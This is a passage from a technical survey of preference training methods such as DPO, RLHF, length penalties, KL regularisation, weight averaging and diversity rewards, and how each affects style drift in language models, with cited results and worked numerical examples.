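In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) use a "consistency weight" to measure how close a response is to the model's own writing. They divide each token's probability by the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible tokens at that position. That sum is the average probability of a token that the model picks itself, so a typical choice scores about 1. In the earlier example with four possible tokens, the sum was 0.664, so the most likely token scores 0.80/0.664, or 1.20, and the least likely scores 0.015. The weight for the whole response is the geometric mean of these ratios. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's own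 responses averaged 1.01, compared with 0.60 for responses by the larger Qwen2.5-72B. For Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 0.91 and 0.54.

Sampling from the model closes this gap, but the model can still drift towards whatever the judge favours. Suppose we sample five answers per prompt from the model that writes lists 20% of the time. If the judge ignores formatting, lists make up 20% of both the chosen and the rejected responses. If the judge always scores a list above a paragraph, the chosen response is a list whenever at least one of the five is, which happens 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). The rejected response is a list only when all five are, which happens 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵).

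Taking more samples increases the influence of the judge's preferences on which response is chosen. With 20 samples, the chosen response in this example would be a list 99% of the time. Xiao and colleagues found that increasing the number of samples from five to as many as 200 did not reliably improve their models and made some worse. Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one gave the lowest training loss but not the best models, which they attribute to overfitting. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, choosing a response about two standard deviations above the average score and rejecting one about two below worked better, raising the win rate by about three points to 48.2%. A reward model's stylistic biases may also matter most in its most extreme scores, though the study did not examine the style of the selected responses.

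Converting reward scores into preference pairs may worsen length bias. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) found that DPO and another method that learns from pairs produced models with a strong length bias, whereas two methods that use the reward model's scores directly did not. In a pair, a response that wins narrowly, and only because of its length, gets the same label as one that wins decisively on content.

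### Whether on-policy data work better

Most of the evidence comes from AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 Turbo compares one model's answers with another's. The usual score is a win rate adjusted for length but not for lists, tone or other features of style.

Wang and colleagues trained three models on responses to the same prompts, written either by the model itself or by Qwen2.5-72B. A Mistral model that had been through SFT but little other post-training did clearly better with Qwen's responses. Llama-3 and Gemma-2, which had more extensive instruction training, did slightly better with their own. Llama-3 reached 48.1% with its own responses and 46.9% with Qwen's, and Gemma-2 reached 68.4% and 65.8%. The choice of outside model made a larger difference, as Gemma-2 reached only 57.2% with responses from Athene-70B.

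In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models for two rounds and compared on-policy pairs with UltraFeedback responses in each round. The same preference model labelled both kinds of data. The table shows the change in win rate from a single round, in percentage points.

| Starting model | Off-policy | On-policy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +3.1 | +9.5 |
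| Zephyr after SFT | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Zephyr after one off-policy round | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Phi-2 after SFT | +0.2 | −1.6 |

Zephyr is the most informative case, since the better source changed after one round of training. Sun and colleagues infer that alignment has an early stage, in which a model needs varied examples of what people prefer, and a later one, in which it needs high-quality responses. They checked this by training Zephyr on responses from Llama-3, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. Training on these responses added 5.4 points in the first round and 8.6 after an off-policy round. To identify a model's stage, they used the preference model to compare the model's responses with the dataset's. If the dataset's usually win, the model is in the early stage. This test predicted the better source in most cases but failed for Zephyr after an on-policy round.

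Which data works better depends on the task as well as the training stage. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) found almost no overall difference for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fully trained assistant, which scored 27.9% after training on UltraFeedback responses and 27.3% after training on its own (on-policy) responses. But on-policy data did better by 5.7 points on mathematics and 7.0 on coding, and worse by 2.9 on creative writing and 3.3 on personal recommendations. Each category contains only some of the 805 prompts, so the smaller gaps are uncertain. If they are real, on-policy data does worst in the tasks where style matters most, possibly because several stories by one model tend to be alike and give the judge little to choose between.

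Several studies favour mixing the two sources. An equal mix raised Li and Khashabi's result to 29.4%. *AIR* (2025) paired one response by the model with responses by others, which beat purely off-policy pairs by 1.4 points and purely on-policy pairs by 2.6. *CroCo* (2026), however, reports that a model with 9 billion parameters gained at most 1.7 points from another model's responses, far less than from its own. It attributes the difference to the source of the responses rather than their quality, but the other model had only 3 billion parameters, so its responses may have been worse.

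These results are win rates, which are an ambiguous guide for a developer trying to preserve a model's style. A lightly trained model that learns from a stronger assistant may win more comparisons partly because it has adopted that assistant's style, which is the side effect the developer wanted to avoid.

Sun and colleagues report one feature of style, average answer length. Two on-policy rounds made Llama-3's answers 29% longer, even though it had written every response in the pairs. A single off-policy round made them 17% shorter. Zephyr's answers became 55% longer after an on-policy round and more than twice as long after an off-policy one. So on-policy data do not prevent drift, and Llama-3 drifted further with them than with off-policy data.

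Wang and colleagues propose a compromise in which a stronger model writes the first few tokens of a response and the model in training completes it. On Gemma-2, this reduced the consistency weight only from 0.91 to 0.90 and raised the win rate from 68.4% to 71.9%. In one example, Gemma-2 refused to describe a specific event but wrote a detailed account when given the opening "A few years ago". The small drop in consistency may understate the effect on style, because the weight is an average over the whole response and readers notice openings.

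They also asked Gemma-2 to rewrite the stronger model's answers in its own tone. The rewritten answers had a consistency weight of 0.68, compared with 0.54 for the originals. Rewriting closed less than half of the gap to Gemma-2's own writing, although some of the remaining gap must come from the content.

### Whose style the chosen responses teach

When the chosen and rejected responses have different authors, the model learns the difference between the authors as well as the difference in quality. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive what DPO would produce with perfect training. If π_c is the distribution that the chosen responses come from and π_r the distribution of the rejected ones, and the two are drawn independently, then

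π_DPO(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × [π_c(y | x) / π_r(y | x)]^(1/β)

If the reference model wrote the rejected responses, then π_r = π_ref. With β = 1, these two terms cancel and the result is exactly π_c, so the trained model writes in the same style as the chosen responses.

With a smaller β, a perfectly trained model overshoots and exaggerates the style of the author it learned from. Suppose the model uses headings in a fifth of its answers and the other author in a third, and the two differ in no other way. The odds of a heading are 1 to 4 for the model and 1 to 2 for the other author, a ratio of 2. At β = 0.1, DPO multiplies the model's odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so headings appear in 99.6% of its answers.

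Pan and colleagues also consider a version that keeps the chosen responses fixed while the current model writes new rejected ones. The updates from a model's own samples roughly cancel out on average, so this training is close to SFT on the chosen responses plus a small penalty for moving away from the reference model. It also doesn't overshoot, because the pressure to add a feature stops once the model uses it as often as the chosen responses do. If a third of the chosen responses have headings, for example, the pressure stops when a third of the model's answers, and so a third of the rejected responses, have them too.

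Their experiments support this. They started from the SFT version of Tülu 3. Continued SFT on the best UltraFeedback responses gave a win rate of 35.8%, and DPO with fresh rejected responses gave 37.6%. With another dataset, the win rates were 18.7% and 19.0%.

In a second set of experiments, a reward model ranked five responses to each prompt from best to worst. When the rejected response was always the worst, improving the chosen response from the second-worst to the best raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen response was always the best, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% as the rejected response varied. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen responses largely determines how well DPO works.

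"Quality" here means a score from a reward model trained on Skywork data, the source of the preference for lists and padding that Bharadwaj and colleagues measured. Raising the quality of the chosen responses added 10.7 points to the win rate on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo's preferences affect the result, but only 1.1 points on school mathematics. It also added 6.1 points on TruthfulQA, so the improvement was not only in presentation, though style was probably part of what made a chosen response "best".

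If a stronger assistant writes the chosen responses, a developer should therefore expect the model to pick up that assistant's style along with its knowledge, regardless of who writes the rejected ones. To keep its original style, the model has to write the chosen responses too, which limits how good they can be.

### Pairs that control for style

Pairs made from a reference answer and the model's own answer may teach little besides style. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) taught models new facts by first training them on text containing the facts, then running DPO with the reference answer chosen and the model's answer rejected. An AI judge rated the rejected answer factually correct in about two thirds of the pairs on one test and 85% on another. On the second test, standard DPO lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 73.8%. The model was learning to avoid correct answers because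 they differed from the reference answers in length or wording.

The solution is to swap the labels on the pairs in which both answers are correct. If a share p of the pairs contains a real error, each swapped pair gets a weight of p/(1 − p). For example, if two of five pairs contain a real error, the weight is 2/3. The three swapped pairs then push against the reference style with a total weight of 3 × 2/3 = 2, which cancels the other two pairs' push toward it. Accuracy on the second test rose to 98.2%.

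The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and it assumes that the difference in style is the same in every pair. In practice, the model's style still changed. On the first test, the model tended to omit its reasoning before DPO, but afterwards it wrote answers of about 200 words that included its reasoning. By the end of training, 14% of its answers repeated text until they reached the length limit. A different method, which corrects only for length, reduced the answers to two words. Yamamoto and Kawahara were trying to improve accuracy, but their results also show that removing a style signal from the data does not ensure that style stays the same.

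Another approach adds pairs of equally good responses that differ only in style and labels them at random. Yamamoto and Kawahara credit this method, tie training, to Moya and colleagues (2026). For such a pair, the average loss is

−½ log σ(m) − ½ log σ(−m)

where m is the margin in the DPO loss. This is smallest at m = 0, when neither style has gained on the other. Ties therefore exert no average push when training begins, but they resist once the model starts to drift. They act like a penalty on one kind of change, whereas the swapped pairs push back from the first step.

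*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) creates ties, or pairs of equally good responses, by keeping the content of the winning response and changing only irrelevant attributes. It then looks for the ties that are most useful to train on. It tests models on new comparisons in which those attributes are associated with the better response, the worse one, or neither. A model that has learned to ignore an attribute should do equally well on all three kinds of comparison. Developers could use the same test to check whether a model is influenced by lists or flattery.

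A possible drawback of closely matched pairs is likelihood displacement, the problem that CHES filtering addresses.

### Correcting the reward model

Developers who use on-policy data can also change the reward model that judges the answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues further trained reward models on data that included counterfactual pairs, built like the rewritten answers in their tests, with the exaggerated version marked as worse. The reward models then disagreed with the majority of human judges on 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%. The average gap between how often the reward models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Performance on a general test of reward models stayed about the same.

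The reward models still disagreed with people on almost a third of the pairs. Always marking the exaggerated version as worse also teaches a reward model to penalise the feature rather than ignore it. That is reasonable for padding but harder to justify for lists, which people also liked. Random labels, as in tie training, would come closer to teaching it to ignore the feature, and labels from human judges would let it keep preferences that people share. The figures measure the reward models' choices, not how much training with them would change a language model's writing.

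### From informal to formal writing

A preference dataset in one style can affect a model's writing in quite different settings. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B on informal summaries of Reddit posts and then asking it for formal summaries of news articles. When the model had only been through SFT on Reddit summaries, an AI judge preferred its summaries to human ones 59.6% of the time for Reddit posts and 36.1% for news. DPO on Reddit preferences raised these figures to 89.9% and 58.1%. The preferences helped less with news than with Reddit posts, so the gap between the two widened from 24 points to 32.

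Including some formal writing in the SFT data reduced the gap more reliably. SFT on a mixture of Reddit and news summaries gave 61.6% and 57.3%. Order also mattered, with the model scoring 56.4% on news when it learned from news summaries first and Reddit summaries second, but 35.2% the other way round. One would expect the opposite if the most recent training set the style. The researchers suggest that early exposure to the formal style gave the model a stable foundation, while late exposure damaged its general ability to summarise.

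The most successful method on news used a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, to write new summaries of the articles. Each preference pair marked the larger model's summary as chosen and the original human summary as rejected. SFT on the larger model's summaries alone reached 83.4% on news, and a tenth of the data worked just as well, so it takes relatively few examples to transfer a style. But the trained models also copied the larger model's narrow style, and their summaries became very repetitive. They scored 0.06 to 0.07 for variety of meaning, compared with 0.30 for SFT on mixed human summaries, and their score for variety of word sequences fell from about 0.86 to 0.51. Some loss of variety is welcome in factual summaries, because it can mean fewer invented details, but the same data would be a poor choice for fiction.

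Karouzos and colleagues also trained models on preferences from a Reddit forum for engineers and tested them on questions from a cooking forum. Win rates were about the same on both, but the answers suggest that the training transferred less well than those rates imply. The researchers report that the models often answered cooking questions like engineers, and that the AI judge frequently rated those answers as helpful. Asked whether the vegetables under a roasting turkey served a purpose, the base model said that they flavour the gravy. After DPO on the engineers' preferences, the model explained how vegetables soak up fat that might otherwise smoke or catch fire.

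## Keeping the model close through the training objective

Developers can also limit style drift by changing what training optimises. Different methods preserve different properties, such as the probability of the chosen responses, the length of answers or the ability to predict ordinary documents. Preserving one of these often does not stop the others from changing.

### Beta and the KL penalty

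β is the simplest control. In theory, training multiplies the odds of a stylistic feature by exp(Δ/β), so a larger β weakens the effect of every preference. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, saw this in practice when they trained Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and on Reddit summaries. They tried β values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and smaller values gave longer answers on average. But a larger β holds back improvements in content as much as changes in style.

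β works differently in RLHF and DPO. In RLHF, the model writes new responses throughout training, and the program subtracts β × log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] from the reward of each one. The penalty therefore applies to whatever the model currently writes, including responses that no rater has seen. In DPO, β only scales the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, and no part of the loss depends on anything else the model might write.

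Suppose that training the model that opens 60% of its answers with "Certainly" raises this rate to 90% as a side effect. In RLHF, the change adds 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23, to the KL divergence. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty lowers the reward by 0.023, which is enough to push the rate back down if the word doesn't otherwise raise the reward. The DPO loss doesn't change with the rate, because "Certainly" is absent from the preference pairs.

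In DPO, β sets how far the model must separate the preferred response from the rejected one before the push to separate them fades. To reach a margin of 3, the difference between the two responses' log-ratios must be 6 at β = 0.5 but 300 at β = 0.01. The push never reaches zero, so the separation can keep growing as long as training continues. The loss does not directly keep the model close to the reference model on responses outside the dataset. This fits the proof by Pipano and colleagues that the DPO loss also follows from a penalty covering only the dataset's responses.

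RLHF's penalty has gaps too. It covers only the training prompts, rises little when a model abandons a minority style, and preserves only the reference model's style. Gou and Nguyen (2024), in *Mixed Preference Optimization*, trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on pairs that a reward model could easily tell apart. They then ran reinforcement learning on the harder prompts, with the penalty measured from the DPO model instead of the SFT model. On Reddit summaries, the average reward reached 3.78, compared with 3.46 for ordinary RLHF and 1.11 after SFT. They argue that the SFT model is a poor reference. That is reasonable if DPO's changes are welcome, but a penalty measured from the DPO model also preserves any unwanted habits that DPO introduced.

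### Small steps and early stopping

A low learning rate and a short run limit how far the parameters can move in any direction. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) ran DPO for one pass through the data at a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁷, about a thirtieth of the rate used for SFT.

One reason to stop training early is that chosen responses often gain probability before they lose it. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) showed this in *3D-Properties*, using a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses. At first, DPO raised the chosen responses and lowered the rejected ones. Later the chosen responses declined too, and probability moved to two responses that appeared in no pair. The summarisation runs by Pipano and colleagues followed a similar course. Their DPO model beat its starting point after the first of four epochs, but not after the later ones.

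Early stopping preserves style only if the useful changes come before the changes in style. Changes in length or formatting could well come earlier, because the same change fits almost every prompt. The DPO loss can keep falling while the text gets worse, so a developer can't use it to decide when to stop. They would have to sample answers at intervals during training and check both their quality and stylistic features, such as the share of answers that contain lists.

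### Adding a supervised term

Another common remedy for likelihood displacement is to keep training on the chosen responses during DPO:

loss = DPO loss − w × log π(y_c | x)

The weight w sets the strength of the added SFT term. Cho and colleagues point out that the total push on the chosen response is β × [1 − σ(m)] + w. With the common settings β = 0.1 and w = 1, the SFT term starts out 20 times as strong as the DPO term. The DPO term shrinks as the margin m grows, while the SFT term stays constant.

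The term stops the chosen responses from losing probability, but it does not keep the model close to where it started. In a long training run that Cho and colleagues used to expose training dynamics, the term pushed the probability of the chosen responses towards 100%, and the KL divergence from the reference model became large, as it did under plain DPO. Smaller weights did not solve the problem, because at w = 0.01 or 0.1 the loss behaved much like DPO's and shared its weakness. Yan and colleagues, who also tried an SFT term, describe a similar trade-off between making DPO more stable and continuing to learn from the preferences.

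The effect on style resembles that of SFT on the chosen responses before DPO. If 60% of them contain lists, the added term pulls the model towards using lists in 60% of its responses. One advantage is that the reference model stays the same, so the measured KL divergence includes this drift.

Jian and colleagues combine SFT and DPO in a nested problem, in which SFT supplies the starting point for the preference step. They also add a penalty proportional to

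max(0, |g_r| − |g_c|)

where |g_c| and |g_r| are the lengths of the gradients for the chosen and rejected responses. The chosen response's log-probability changes in proportion to g_c·g_c − g_c·g_r, and g_c·g_r can never exceed |g_c| × |g_r|. If the rejected response's gradient is no longer than the chosen one's, a small enough step therefore cannot lower the chosen response. The method outperformed DPO on reasoning and summarisation, but training has to compute and adjust gradient lengths as well as the usual loss.

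### Limiting the push on rejected responses

Several other losses share DPO's form, −log σ(margin), but change how the chosen and rejected responses contribute to the margin. In all of them, a larger margin means a lower loss. DPO's margin is β(a − b), where a is the chosen response's log-ratio, log[π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)], and b is the rejected response's.

The table shows how each objective treats the two outcomes to which DPO assigns the same loss. In the first, the probability of the chosen response doubles and that of the rejected one halves. In the second, the probability of the chosen response halves and that of the rejected one falls to an eighth of its original value.

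| Loss | Margin ÷ β | First outcome | Second outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | a − b | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| DPO-Positive (κ = 5) | a − b − κ × max(0, −a) | 1.39 | −2.08 |
| DPO-Shift (f = 0.95) | a − f × b | 1.35 | 1.28 |
| BDPO (λ = 0.5) | a − log(λeᵇ + 1 − λ) | 0.98 | −0.12 |
| SquaredPO | a × e⁻ᵃ − b × e⁻ᵇ | 1.73 | 15.2 |

DPO-Positive, which Cho and colleagues credit to Pal and colleagues (2024), adds a penalty whenever the chosen response is less probable than under the reference model. Above that level, it is identical to DPO. It therefore keeps the chosen response's probability from falling but does little to raise it. In a small test with four prompts, Cho and colleagues found that one chosen response stayed almost exactly at its original probability while responses outside the data became more probable.

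BDPO replaces the rejected response's probability with a mixture of the trained and reference models' probabilities. This mixture is always at least a fraction 1 − λ of the response's original probability, so lowering the rejected response can add only a limited amount to the margin. Any further gain has to come from the chosen response. The mixture also limits how far the chosen response can fall. The margin starts at zero, and if it never drops below zero for a pair, the chosen response keeps at least a fraction 1 − λ of its original probability, which is half when λ = 0.5.

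That guarantee covers a single pair whose loss never rises. When a model trains on thousands of pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss for some pairs rises. BDPO also sets no upper limit on the chosen response's probability. For a single pair, its ideal solution raises that probability to 1, which is as far from the original range of styles as a model can get. However, in the long training run, BDPO and DPO-Positive both stayed much closer to the reference model than DPO did, with or without the SFT term.

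SquaredPO, by Pipano and colleagues, divides β by the ratio of a response's current probability to its original one. They derived this change by replacing the function behind the KL penalty with one whose minimum is at the original probability, so that the penalty no longer favours lowering the probability of responses in the dataset. The table shows that the loss still gives a much larger margin to the second outcome, in which both responses become less probable.

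SquaredPO seems to protect the chosen response's probability because its training pressure fades sooner than DPO's. At β = 0.01, DPO reaches a margin of 3 only when the chosen and rejected responses' log-ratios differ by 300. SquaredPO reaches the same margin once the rejected response's log-ratio falls to about −4.25, even if the chosen response's has not changed. After that, little pressure remains to lower the chosen response's probability. This matches the measurements, in which chosen responses still lost probability, but less than under DPO and without the extreme falls.

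The summaries also did not get worse with longer training, as they had with DPO. GPT-4 chose them over the starting model's in 50.8% of comparisons after one epoch, 50.6% after two and 51.0% after four. The method therefore barely improved on the starting model, although Pipano and colleagues had not tuned its settings.

### The price of protecting chosen responses

DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a number f slightly below 1. Its margin can be rewritten as

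β × [f × (a − b) + (1 − f) × a]

With f = 0.95, the update is 95% ordinary DPO and 5% a term that only raises the probability of the chosen response. Unlike a separate SFT term, this extra term shrinks with the rest of the update as the margin grows.

This protection usually leaves the chosen response less separated from the rejected one. Yang and colleagues prove that, compared with a DPO step, a DPO-Shift step changes the chosen response's log-probability by an amount proportional to (1 − f) × g_c·g_r, and changes the gap between the two responses by an amount proportional to (1 − f) × (g_c·g_r − g_r·g_r). For Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, they estimated that g_c·g_r was positive for 71.4% of pairs, which means DPO-Shift helps the chosen response, and that g_c·g_r − g_r·g_r was negative for 81.7%, which means it separates the two responses less than DPO does.

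In the earlier example, DPO lowered the chosen response's log-probability by 0.6 and widened the gap by 1.8. Stopping that fall would require f = 0.625, and the gap would then widen by only 0.9. At f = 0.95, the chosen response's log-probability would still fall by 0.52.

Values of f above 1 are dangerous. At f = 1.05, lowering the probabilities of both responses by the same proportion increases the margin, so training can reduce the loss by making every response in the dataset less likely. A Llama model trained this way soon produced unreadable text.

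The same trade-off applies to BDPO, although Cho and colleagues do not present it that way. At the start of training, BDPO pushes on the rejected response λ times as hard as on the chosen one. With λ = 0.5, its first step is therefore the same as DPO-Shift's with f = 0.5. The relative push on the rejected response then weakens further as that response becomes less likely.

The benchmark results for these two settings conflict. DPO-Shift with f = 0.5 scored lower than DPO on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4o rated out of 10, at 6.12 against 6.51 for Llama 3 8B and 6.15 against 6.88 for Qwen 2 7B. BDPO with λ = 0.5 scored higher than DPO on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, at 27.2 against 25.3 for a small Qwen model and 74.3 against 72.7 for a larger one. The models and tests differ, and BDPO's loss behaves differently later in training, so these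 results do not show how much the trade-off hurts performance.

Small differences between the methods deserve little weight because Cho and colleagues ran each configuration only once, on a test with 541 prompts. For Llama, DPO-Shift's result fell from 6.74 at f = 0.9 to 6.44 at f = 0.95, then rose to 6.51 for DPO, which looks more like noise than a trend.

There is even less evidence about style. Yang and colleagues observed that DPO-Shift's answers were more concise than DPO's. They also measured how well each model predicted UltraFeedback's chosen responses. A typical token in those responses had a probability of about 22% under DPO-Shift and 5% under DPO. Since other models wrote the responses, this measures how close each model is to the dataset's style, and a model could score higher while moving away from its own style.

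### Penalising length

Where a developer knows which habit to prevent, the objective can include a charge for it. Park and colleagues subtract a fixed amount p from the reward for every token in a response. The same derivation that leads to DPO then gives the margin

β(a − b) + p × (length of y_c − length of y_r)

If the chosen response is longer than the rejected one, the margin starts above zero, so training pushes less on that pair. It pushes more if the chosen response is shorter. With p = 0.01, a pair whose chosen response is 50 tokens longer starts with a margin of 0.5 and gets about 76% of the usual push, while a pair whose chosen response is 50 tokens shorter gets about 124%.

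In the datasets, chosen responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the Anthropic data and 37.9 against 35.2 in the Reddit data. Ordinary DPO still produced answers about twice as long on average. With the length term, answers were much closer in length to the SFT model's, though still a little longer.

This did not noticeably reduce quality. GPT-4's preference for the answers rose slightly on the Anthropic data and fell slightly on the Reddit data, but neither change was statistically significant. The length term also allowed a smaller β. Some models trained with the length term and a smaller β gave answers of the same average length as models trained at β = 0.5, but their win rates were almost 20% higher on the Anthropic data and almost 15% higher on the Reddit data.

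These models also had a higher KL divergence from the reference model than the β = 0.5 models did, despite the similar length, so something other than length had changed more. Park and colleagues did not examine what, but *BA-DPO* found that penalising length can increase the use of markdown. Penalising one feature is therefore a poor way to keep the whole style the same, even though it controls that feature well.

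The length penalty also has to be about the right size. In the ideal solution at β = 0.1, a penalty of 0.01 per token divides the relative probability of a response by e for every ten extra tokens. If raters' bias towards length adds less than 0.01 per token to the reward, the model's answers become shorter than they were before training.

### Mixing in pretraining text

The InstructGPT models that Ouyang and colleagues released also kept training on pretraining documents during RLHF. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that a coefficient, γ, sets the strength of this extra term, and that its purpose was to repair losses on public language-processing tests. The objective is

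expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) + γ × average log π(document)

where the average runs over pretraining documents. With γ = 0, this is ordinary RLHF. Labelers preferred both versions to GPT-3. They even preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with the mix to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters.

The added term discourages some changes that the KL penalty penalizes only lightly. Suppose a fifth of the documents on some subject are lists, and training reduces the model's share of lists on that subject from 20% to 0.1%. A KL penalty averaged over the model's own responses rises by only 0.22, because the model now rarely writes lists. The loss in log-probability averaged over the documents is 0.88, and it grows without limit as the model's share of lists approaches zero.

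However, the term protects the model's ability to continue documents, while users mostly see its replies to requests. A model could still predict lists, slang and legal prose in documents while answering every question in the same polished manner. The 55-word answer about Lori and serendipity came from an InstructGPT model, so the pretraining mix did not keep its answers as short as a person's. The method also needs suitable pretraining text and extra computation at every update.

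### Averaging the weights

A developer can also undo part of the drift after preference training, by averaging the model's parameters, or weights, with those of the reference model:

new weights = (1 − s) × reference weights + s × tuned weights

Setting s = 0 gives the reference model, and s = 1 gives the tuned model. One training run is enough to try many values of s, but each new value of β requires another run.

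The likely effect is easiest to work out for a related operation, averaging the log-probabilities of the two models. If the tuned model has reached the ideal solution, the averaged model is

π_s(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)¹⁻ˢ × π_opt(y | x)ˢ ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(s × r(x, y)/β)

This is the ideal solution for a penalty of β/s, so averaging halfway has the same effect as doubling β. The model whose share of lists rose from 20% to 65% at β = 0.5 would drop to 40%, the same share as training at β = 1 would have produced.

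Averaging two models' weights approximates averaging their log-probabilities when training has changed the weights only slightly, because small changes in weights alter log-probabilities roughly in proportion. After larger changes, the approximation can fail, and the averaged model may be worse than either original.

Averaging also shrinks useful changes along with unwanted ones, and a halfway average may leave a strong habit in place. In the example of a 52.4% preference at β = 0.01, training raised a feature from 1% of responses to 99%, and the feature still appears in about 55% of responses from the halfway average.

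In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that the KL divergence between the original and tuned models on a new task predicted how much the model forgot when learning that task. It was a much better predictor than the size of the weight changes, which did not predict forgetting consistently. It is therefore safer to choose s by comparing the models' outputs than their weights.

### What on-policy reinforcement learning preserves

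Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, with either SFT or reinforcement learning. The reward depended only on whether an answer was correct, and they used no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings, then tested them on unrelated benchmarks. Where the two methods did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning had damaged other abilities much less.

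Shenfeld and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's smaller drift from the original model to its use of the model's own samples. It reinforces answers the model already gives with some frequency, whereas SFT can pull the model towards answers written in any style. Another group had attributed the difference to the training signal from wrong answers. But when Shenfeld and colleagues compared methods with and without that signal, training on the model's own samples kept it closer to the original in both cases.

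The researchers also trained a small network to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. For an image of an even digit, any even digit counted as correct, so the network could answer in many equally good ways. The KL divergence from the original network explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method they used, compared with 71% in the language models.

For this simple task, the researchers could calculate which fully correct set of labels required the smallest KL divergence. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on answers from a network already trained with reinforcement learning caused about as much forgetting as reinforcement learning itself. The amount of forgetting depended on the distribution of answers that the network learned, not on the algorithm.

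The closest model to the original that always answers correctly, as measured by the KL divergence used in RLHF, is the original with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up. This keeps the styles of the correct answers in the same proportions, so if 20% of the original's correct answers were lists, 20% of the new model's answers are lists too. A developer can approximate this model by sampling answers from the original, discarding the wrong ones and running SFT on the rest.

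The reward in preference training is rarely this neutral. A reward model may score two correct answers differently because of their style, and training then moves the model towards the higher-scoring style, even when the model writes every response itself. A neutral reward doesn't guarantee variety either. When GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded the answers 1 and 2 equally, most of their models still ended up giving only one of them. Shenfeld and colleagues measured abilities, not style, and a model's writing can change while its score on a knowledge test stays the same.

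### Rewarding variety

Some objectives directly oppose the loss of variety. The KL penalty in RLHF already contains a reward for it, because

−β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β × entropy of π + β × average log π_ref(y | x)

Entropy is the average of −log π(y | x), and it is higher when a model spreads probability over more responses. The other term favours responses that the reference model considers likely. Giving entropy its own weight, τ, changes the ideal solution to

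π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(β/τ) × exp(r(x, y)/τ)

In theory, this can cancel typicality bias. A bias of strength α raises the exponent to (β + α)/τ, so setting τ = β + α returns it to 1. In the earlier example of three equally good answers, where α was 0.57 and β was 0.1, setting τ = 0.67 restores their original shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. But real differences in quality also have less influence, because the formula now divides them by 0.67 instead of 0.1, so bad answers become more likely along with unusual good ones.

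*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) keeps the DPO loss, with β = 0.1, but changes how developers pick the pairs. Among the responses whose reward exceeds a threshold, they choose the one that differs most from the model's other responses, instead of the one with the highest reward. The method aims to make all high-reward responses about equally likely. If it fully succeeded, the three answers would each have a probability of one third, which is more varied than the reference model's 50%, 30% and 20% but doesn't preserve those proportions.

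Rewarding variety can therefore pull a model away from its original style. Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) measured how far in *Creative Priming*, where they trained Qwen3-8B in three ways. All three rewarded good answers for differing from one another, and also rewarded answers whose meaning differed from what the starting model would write. They then sampled 64 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts.

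Two of the methods trained the answering model with reinforcement learning. Diversified GRPO multiplied an answer's quality score by its average distance in meaning from the other answers in its group. DARLING used a classifier to group answers by meaning and gave more reward to those in small groups. The third method, creative priming, left the answering model unchanged and trained a second model to write short guidance for each prompt.

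| | Starting model | DARLING | Diversified GRPO | Creative priming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct answers out of 64 | 18 | 28 | 33 | 45 |
| Quality score out of 100 | 90.5 | 88.4 | 77.3 | 85.7 |
| Length in tokens | 261 | 410 | 23 | 141 |
| Words per sentence | 12.9 | 11.4 | 5.4 | 20.9 |
| Answers with a list | 43% | 86% | 0.5% | 8% |
| Answers with bold type | 81% | 88% | 0.5% | 40% |
| Difference in function words | 0 | 0.138 | 0.087 | 0.045 |

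All three increased variety but changed style in very different ways. DARLING made answers 57% longer and doubled the use of lists. Diversified GRPO cut the average answer to 23 tokens and removed nearly all formatting. When asked to name one UFC fighter, the DARLING model wrote a bulleted analysis of Khabib Nurmagomedov's career, while the Diversified GRPO model gave only a fighter's name and nickname.

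Differences in how the methods score quality may explain part of this contrast. DARLING used the reward model's score directly, so if the reward model favoured lists or length, adding more of either could keep raising the reward. Diversified GRPO passed the score through a function that levels off above a threshold, so a short answer could earn nearly the maximum reward for quality. DARLING also trained for ten epochs and the other two methods for two, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of scoring.

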